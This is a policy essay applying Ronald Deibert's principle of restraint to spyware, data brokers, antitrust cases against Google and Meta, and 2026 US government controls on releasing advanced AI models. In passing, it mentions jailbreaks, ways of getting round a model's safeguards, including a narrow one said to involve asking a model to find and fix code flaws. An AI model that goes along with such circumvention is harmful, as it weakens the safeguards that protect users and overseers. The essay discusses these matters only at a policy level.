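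In a June 2026 interview with iMEdD Lab, Deibert discussed "advertising intelligence", surveillance that uses the data phones send to advertisers. An agency that can buy a record of a person's movements from a data broker may not need to hack the phone or ask a judge for approval. Only limits on what companies collect would close this gap. Deibert also called the spyware scandals symptoms of a decline in checks and balances and the rule of law, and he thought the business model of social media was a major cause of that decline. The business model can explain why so much data is for sale, but it does less to explain Graphite and Pegasus, spyware that governments pay for directly.

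### Deibert on AI

*Reset* presents AI mostly as a way to make existing forms of power more effective. Diamond's review mentions it in two places: social media companies use it to fit their products to each person's anxieties and biases, and the Chinese government is investing heavily in it for surveillance. Deibert and Petra Molnar had already warned in *The Globe and Mail* in 2018 about the human rights implications of using AI in Canada's immigration system. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Deibert's account of the Citizen Lab's investigations, is mainly about spyware and espionage.

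In October 2025 Deibert told the *Financial Post*, as quoted in Citizen Lab's *Canada isn’t doing its part to stop AI government surveillance* (2025), that it was astonishing how AI companies could experiment on human populations "largely unrestrained". He wanted "some kind of wrapping" around the technology to control the harm. That month he also signed an open letter rejecting the Canadian government's "national sprint", a thirty-day consultation on AI policy. In January 2026 he said he did not want to "lend credibility to such flawed processes", according to Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026), and called for much more transparency from AI companies and for updated privacy laws. Other critics objected to the short timetable and the government's reliance on industry, and launched their own consultation.

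In these statements, Deibert does not say who should test an advanced AI model before its release, what the test should measure, or who could stop the release. His rules for platforms still partly apply to these models. Inspectors could examine a model as they would a recommendation algorithm, and the limits on data collection could cover what people type into a chatbot.

But AI also puts Deibert's measures in conflict with one another. He wants companies to keep less data and to prevent abuse, but preventing abuse can require keeping data. When the American developer Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for thirty days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses the data to study and stop "jailbreaks", ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A sensible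 rule would allow the thirty days, forbid any other use of the data, and let an inspector confirm that the company deletes it.

### Who checks the government when it checks the developer?

In 2026 the US government began to control which AI models companies could release. Deibert's proposals don't cover this case, but it is a good test of the principle of restraint because both the government and the companies hold dangerous powers.

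In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such advanced hacking abilities that the company at first offered it only to selected users. Fable 5, a model for the general public, had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This section of the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

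Ten days later, Anthropic received a directive under export control law that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. It said that the directive gave no specifics, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said that other public models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but without written reasons from the government, outsiders could not check either side's account.

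The controls lasted less than three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its future models before release. OpenAI, its main rival, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). They seem right, because a company that has just watched a rival lose its best products overnight is not really free to decline a government request.

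Deibert's principle is compatible with government intervention, because Anthropic would hold the kind of unchecked power he objects to if it alone judged whether its hacking tool was safe to sell. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. The problem is that so few people could check the government in turn.

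Congress had passed no law setting up the system. The order says it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that wanted to sue would need other grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model or explain how the agencies would pay for the work. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider habit of governing by executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

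The public could not read the rules either, because the administration did not publish the voluntary framework it had finished by 1 August. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents that month under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It objected, as Allen (2026) puts it in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive was acting without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

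The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld thirty records, totaling sixty pages, and said it could not release any part of them. They included the seven-page framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents.

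Some of this secrecy is justified. If the government published its test of hacking ability, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and criminals might learn what to look for. That is a reason to hide the test questions, but not to hide which law the government is relying on, how a company can appeal, or who the trusted partners are. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders have no good way to tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one when the rules are hidden.

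The choice of the NSA is also a problem. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws, and the order puts it in charge of deciding which models the government should see first. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, which the Congressional Research Service also describes, tells the government to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. Deibert's 2012 objection to putting closed agencies in charge of defending an open network applies here too. The NSA's expertise is valuable, but it should advise a body that has no use for the models itself.

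The Department of Defense had also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That refusal was a check on the government. There is no proof that the June directive was punishment for it, but when a government can shut down a company's main product without giving written reasons, the threat alone can discourage companies from refusing.

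A better arrangement would still let the executive act quickly. It could suspend a model for, say, fourteen days if it gave the developer and a judge its reasons in writing. The suspension would then lapse unless the judge extended it, and Congress could end it sooner. The Center for American Progress recommends something close to this, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. Where the evidence is secret, the judge could hear it in private, as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does with requests for wiretaps. That court, however, usually heard only the government's lawyers, and it approved the mass collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court held unlawful in 2015 after Snowden had exposed it. An AI developer could contest the suspension, but its interests are not the same as the public's, and it may prefer a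 quiet deal to a long fight. The judge should therefore also hear from an independent expert with a security clearance, and should publish as much of the ruling as possible.

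## Restraint compared with antitrust and human rights

Most proposals for limiting technology companies rest on antitrust or human rights, and Deibert draws on both. Suppose a large social media platform records where its users go and sells the records to a police agency that has no warrant. Under Deibert's principle, the sale is wrong because two powerful organisations arranged it and nobody outside them could have stopped it. He would limit what the platform may collect and require the police to get a warrant from a judge. A human rights lawyer would object to the sale for other reasons, and an antitrust lawyer might not object at all.

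### "20 little Facebooks"

Selling location data is not in itself an antitrust offence. A court would ask whether the platform was a monopoly and whether it had gained or kept that position by shutting out rivals. Poor privacy can count as poor quality, but the government would have to show that more competition would have given users something better. A small platform could sell the same records with little antitrust risk.

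Deibert still wants to break up the biggest companies. He told The Herald that the aim was to stop a few people from turning concentrated wealth into concentrated power, but added that breaking up Facebook might only produce "20 little Facebooks". In the location case, the result could be worse than he suggests. All twenty companies might keep recording their users' movements, a police agency refused by one could try the other nineteen, and competition between the sellers would tend to lower the price of the data.

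Google's history gives some support to this worry. Vaheesan (2026) recounts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google at first sold advertisements based on what people searched for, then began tracking users across its services after it went public in 2004, when Wall Street wanted new sources of revenue. Investors could put the same pressure on twenty small companies.

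Google also made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, partly to extend the tracking. Break-ups look more promising when they undo acquisitions. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp's founders publicly opposed advertising and charged some users a dollar a year. Undoing that purchase soon afterward might have given people a large messaging service with a different business model. Deibert's warning applies more to a company split into similar pieces than to one forced to sell what it bought.

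The American legal scholars Tim Wu and Lina Khan have a more general reply. They belong to a school named after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who campaigned against monopolies a century ago. From around 1980, American courts judged monopolies mainly by their effects on consumers, especially on prices. Wu and Khan think concentrated private power is politically dangerous even when prices are low, because very large companies can gain influence over the governments that are supposed to regulate them. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Wu also argues that economic concentration feeds the discontent that brings extremists to power.

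If Khan and others in her school are right, antitrust is one form of restraint. A break-up divides economic power among owners with competing interests, much as Montesquieu wanted to divide public office. It also helps other checks work, since inspectors have a better chance against a company that cannot vastly outspend them. Khan treats antitrust law as only one tool against monopoly, alongside rules on how a dominant company may behave. Her school can therefore agree with Deibert that splitting Facebook into twenty smaller versions of itself would be disappointing.

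Antitrust enforcers need restraining too. Wu told Canadian MPs that the revival of antitrust was "not a party thing", according to openparliament.ca, and cited the first Trump administration's lawsuit to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner. Time Warner owned CNN, which Trump often attacked, and critics suspected that his hostility to the channel was the reason for the lawsuit. The Justice Department denied it. AT&T did not have to rely on the department's good faith, because a court decided the case. In 2018 the judge ruled against the government, and the merger went ahead.

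In *Rebooting Democracy*, Larry Diamond objects that Deibert's programme needs a more detailed answer to market dominance. This seems right, because a general preference for break-ups leaves open which companies to split and where to cut. Diamond adds that it is hard to shrink Western companies while they compete with the Chinese party-state, which he calls the biggest monopolist of all. He says Deibert recognises this difficulty. Republicans have long worried about similar pressures. Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that states with hostile neighbours would build standing armies and strengthen their executives until they lost their liberty. But a company does not need to sell data on its users' movements to the police to keep up with a Chinese rival. The argument from competition is stronger where size brings a technical advantage, as it may in AI, where Diamond fears that Chinese investment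 could overtake the United States.

### The cases against Google and Meta

American judges have been reluctant to break up technology companies. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal agencies had failed in all three of their attempts by September 2026, and trials against Amazon and Apple were still ahead.

The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Vaheesan reports that Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep paying for placement but not for exclusivity, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Both sides appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*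 (2026), the government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the court to throw out the verdict. They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

**Google advertising.** Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had forced publishers to use its ad-selling software if they wanted access to its advertising exchange. In September 2026 she ordered changes to the business but refused to make Google sell any of it, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google has appealed this case as well, and publishers with their own claims are trying to stop the appeal from delaying their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

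The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case after a trial in 2025, ruling that Meta was not currently a monopoly. In October 2026 the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive it, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Boasberg counted TikTok, then under Chinese ownership, among Meta's competitors. Chinese competition therefore helped Meta avoid a break-up, but because of how Boasberg defined the market, not because of the fear of national decline that Diamond describes.

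Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government against Google, thinks the judges were far too timid, since the Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy. The procedure in these cases still fits Deibert's principle well. A public agency accuses the company, an independent judge decides, and a higher court can correct the judge. But this takes years and concerns only competition. Neither judgment against Google was about whether a company may sell location data to the police. Antitrust can also conflict with privacy, because a remedy that helps rivals, such as Mehta's order to share search data, may give more companies access to information about users.

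### Individuals as what security protects

Deibert's 2018 article on cybersecurity is the closest he comes to a theory based on rights. In it, he returns to a question he asked in 2012 about what a government is trying to secure. The prevailing approach, which he calls "national security–centric", aims to secure the state, along with its territory and critical infrastructure. His "human-centric" alternative begins with individuals, wherever they live. According to Citizen Lab's summary, it treats networks as part of the foundation for exercising human rights, including access to information and freedom of association.

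In the *EIA Interview with Ronald Deibert on a Human-Centric Approach to Cybersecurity* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2019), Deibert explains that a government concerned only with its own security will protect networks at home and may subvert them abroad. Suppose an intelligence agency finds a flaw in a popular phone. If the agency thinks only of its rivals, it has a reason to keep the flaw secret and use it against them. But its own citizens use the same phone, as do journalists and dissidents everywhere, so a human-centric policy would favour telling the manufacturer. In his article, Deibert accordingly aims for "indivisible" network security on a planetary scale.

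Deibert still sees a role for the state. He told the interviewer that rights depend on the rule of law, which requires a representative government and police. He thinks people will eventually have to move beyond the system of sovereign states to deal with threats to the whole species. He rejects a single global body for cyberspace, but this long-term ambition is closer to Deudney's than that rejection might suggest. However, he describes a web of interdependencies that would spread liberal principles gradually.

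On the human-centric view, selling location data wrongs users because the records can reveal a visit to a clinic, a lover or a protest. The platform's size doesn't matter. It also shouldn't matter whether the police demanded the records or bought them, although American law has left this open to argument. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company. Government agencies later argued that the ruling did not cover data they could buy on the open market.

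In *Reset*, Deibert also proposes replacing what he calls "digital feudalism" with a set of rights for users. According to Diamond's review, these rights would let people see the data a company holds about them, move it to another platform, and have a professional of their choice take apart and repair their devices.

A right of access could help users of the platform that sold location records find out what it had recorded about them, but only if they thought to ask. Data portability would make it easier to switch to a platform that did not sell such records, and so, like antitrust, would help competition. It would not retrieve anything the police already had. A user's data also includes messages and contact details from other people, who may not want them moved. The right to repair has little to do with this sale, but it would let independent experts look inside devices. It would also help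 phones last longer, which would reduce the environmental damage that Deibert counts among his painful truths.

### Do rights and restraint divide the work?

One possible way to reconcile the two approaches is to use rights to decide what to protect and restraint to decide who must be able to stop a violation. Deibert's 2018 article seems to support this. In it, he asks governments to respect international human rights law and separately calls for "multiple and overlapping forms of independent oversight". In the location case, the right to privacy would explain why the sale matters, and restraint would put a judge between the police and the platform.

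But human rights law also sets requirements for institutions. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state that intercepts communications in bulk needs independent authorisation at the outset, supervision throughout, and independent review afterwards. The court derived these safeguards from the rights to privacy and free expression. A European rights lawyer could reasonably ask what Deibert's theory adds to existing human rights law.

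The advantage of Deibert's restraint over antitrust and human rights law is clearest when no one can yet prove an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government was monitoring them. Secrecy makes this very hard to prove. An inspector with a standing power to examine the surveillance agency can act without an injured plaintiff, and one with the same power over a platform could examine its records before the platform had sold any. This advantage is smaller in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights has been more willing than the US Supreme Court to hear people who cannot prove that a state spied on them.

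Restraint also depends on rights more than the division between them suggests. A council, a judge and an inspector could all approve of tracking everyone who attends a particular mosque, especially if most voters wanted it. The worshippers would then lose their privacy even though every check had operated. Independent institutions make this outcome less likely, but they still need rights that define what they may not approve. The three approaches compare as follows when applied to the sale of location data.

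| Approach | The wrong | Remedy | Enforcer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | The platform may have shut out rivals, leaving users nowhere better to go | A break-up, or rules that open the market | Antitrust agencies, private plaintiffs and courts | The same sale by a small company |
| Human rights | The sale exposes people's private lives without good reason | A warrant requirement, deletion, compensation | Courts and data protection authorities | Often, people who never learn of the sale |
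| Restraint | Nobody outside the deal could stop it | Limits on collection, with a judge and inspectors | Several institutions that check one another | Which uses the checkers should refuse |

Jamie Susskind, a British barrister, tries to combine all three in *The Digital Republic* (2022). His republicanism is closer to Pettit's non-domination than to Deudney's theory of security, so in his view the platform would wrong its users even if it never sold anything. Deibert could accept the book's principles that the law should reduce unaccountable power and that regulation should give the state no more power than it needs.

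Susskind thinks individual rights alone leave people to defend themselves against companies they cannot match. Republican rights would be enforced collectively, through specialised tribunals for technology disputes and an inspectorate to examine companies' internal workings. Republican antitrust would consider a company's social and political power as well as its effect on prices. A merger that gave one company the location records of half the country might be unacceptable even if it made the service cheaper. Susskind also proposes "mini-publics", panels of ordinary citizens who would deliberate on policy questions, such as whether the police should be able to buy location data at all.

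This fills some of the gaps in *Reset*, particularly on how people would enforce their rights and on what antitrust is for. Mini-publics also give citizens something more definite to do than restrain their appetites. But wider grounds for blocking a merger make it easier for a government to punish a company whose news channel it dislikes, and the AT&T case suggests that people will suspect such a motive even under the narrower rules. Deibert's theory is more useful on intelligence agencies and conflicts between states, where a domestic tribunal has little power.

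### When rivals agree to slow down

In September 2026, subscribers used antitrust law to challenge an attempt at restraint by AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing their progress for the sake of safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that four paying subscribers sued the companies on 18 September on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition reduce the value of what their customers pay for.

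The subscribers complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if it asks Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. To win, the subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, and public expressions of support may not amount to one. If they can prove it, good intentions may not be a defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

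A human rights lawyer might favour the slowdown if it reduced a serious threat to people's lives. The implications of Deibert's principle are less obvious, and applying it here extends his theory beyond what he has proposed. The alleged agreement resembles the mutual restraint he hoped for between states, in that each company would limit the others and have good reason to watch for cheating. But the companies would not necessarily be restrained as a group. They could end the slowdown when it became expensive, or use it to protect their lead over smaller competitors, and the public would have no say. A slowdown imposed by law would bind them even if they no longer wanted it, and a court could review its terms.

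The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, makes almost the same point when he warns against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. His case is weaker on what should replace those agreements. High-ranking employees of several AI companies had signed a statement in July that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. If they were right about the pressure, a ban on agreements will leave each company free to slow down but afraid to do so alone. In Deudney's terms, this is the danger of anarchy, and a private cartel is a poor remedy for it.

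Amodei saw the legal problem and asked the government to mediate the discussions or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside the antitrust laws.

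Hawley's suspicion is reasonable, but a waiver can be narrow. In 2015 Congress exempted companies that shared information about cyber threats from antitrust liability, but kept the ban on fixing prices and dividing markets. A similar law for AI could let companies compare dangerous test results and safety methods, with a public record, an outside observer and an expiry date. Letting companies discuss safety is also a much narrower exemption than letting them agree on how fast to develop new models. If a slowdown is necessary, Congress should set its terms, because otherwise the companies would decide for themselves when to end it.
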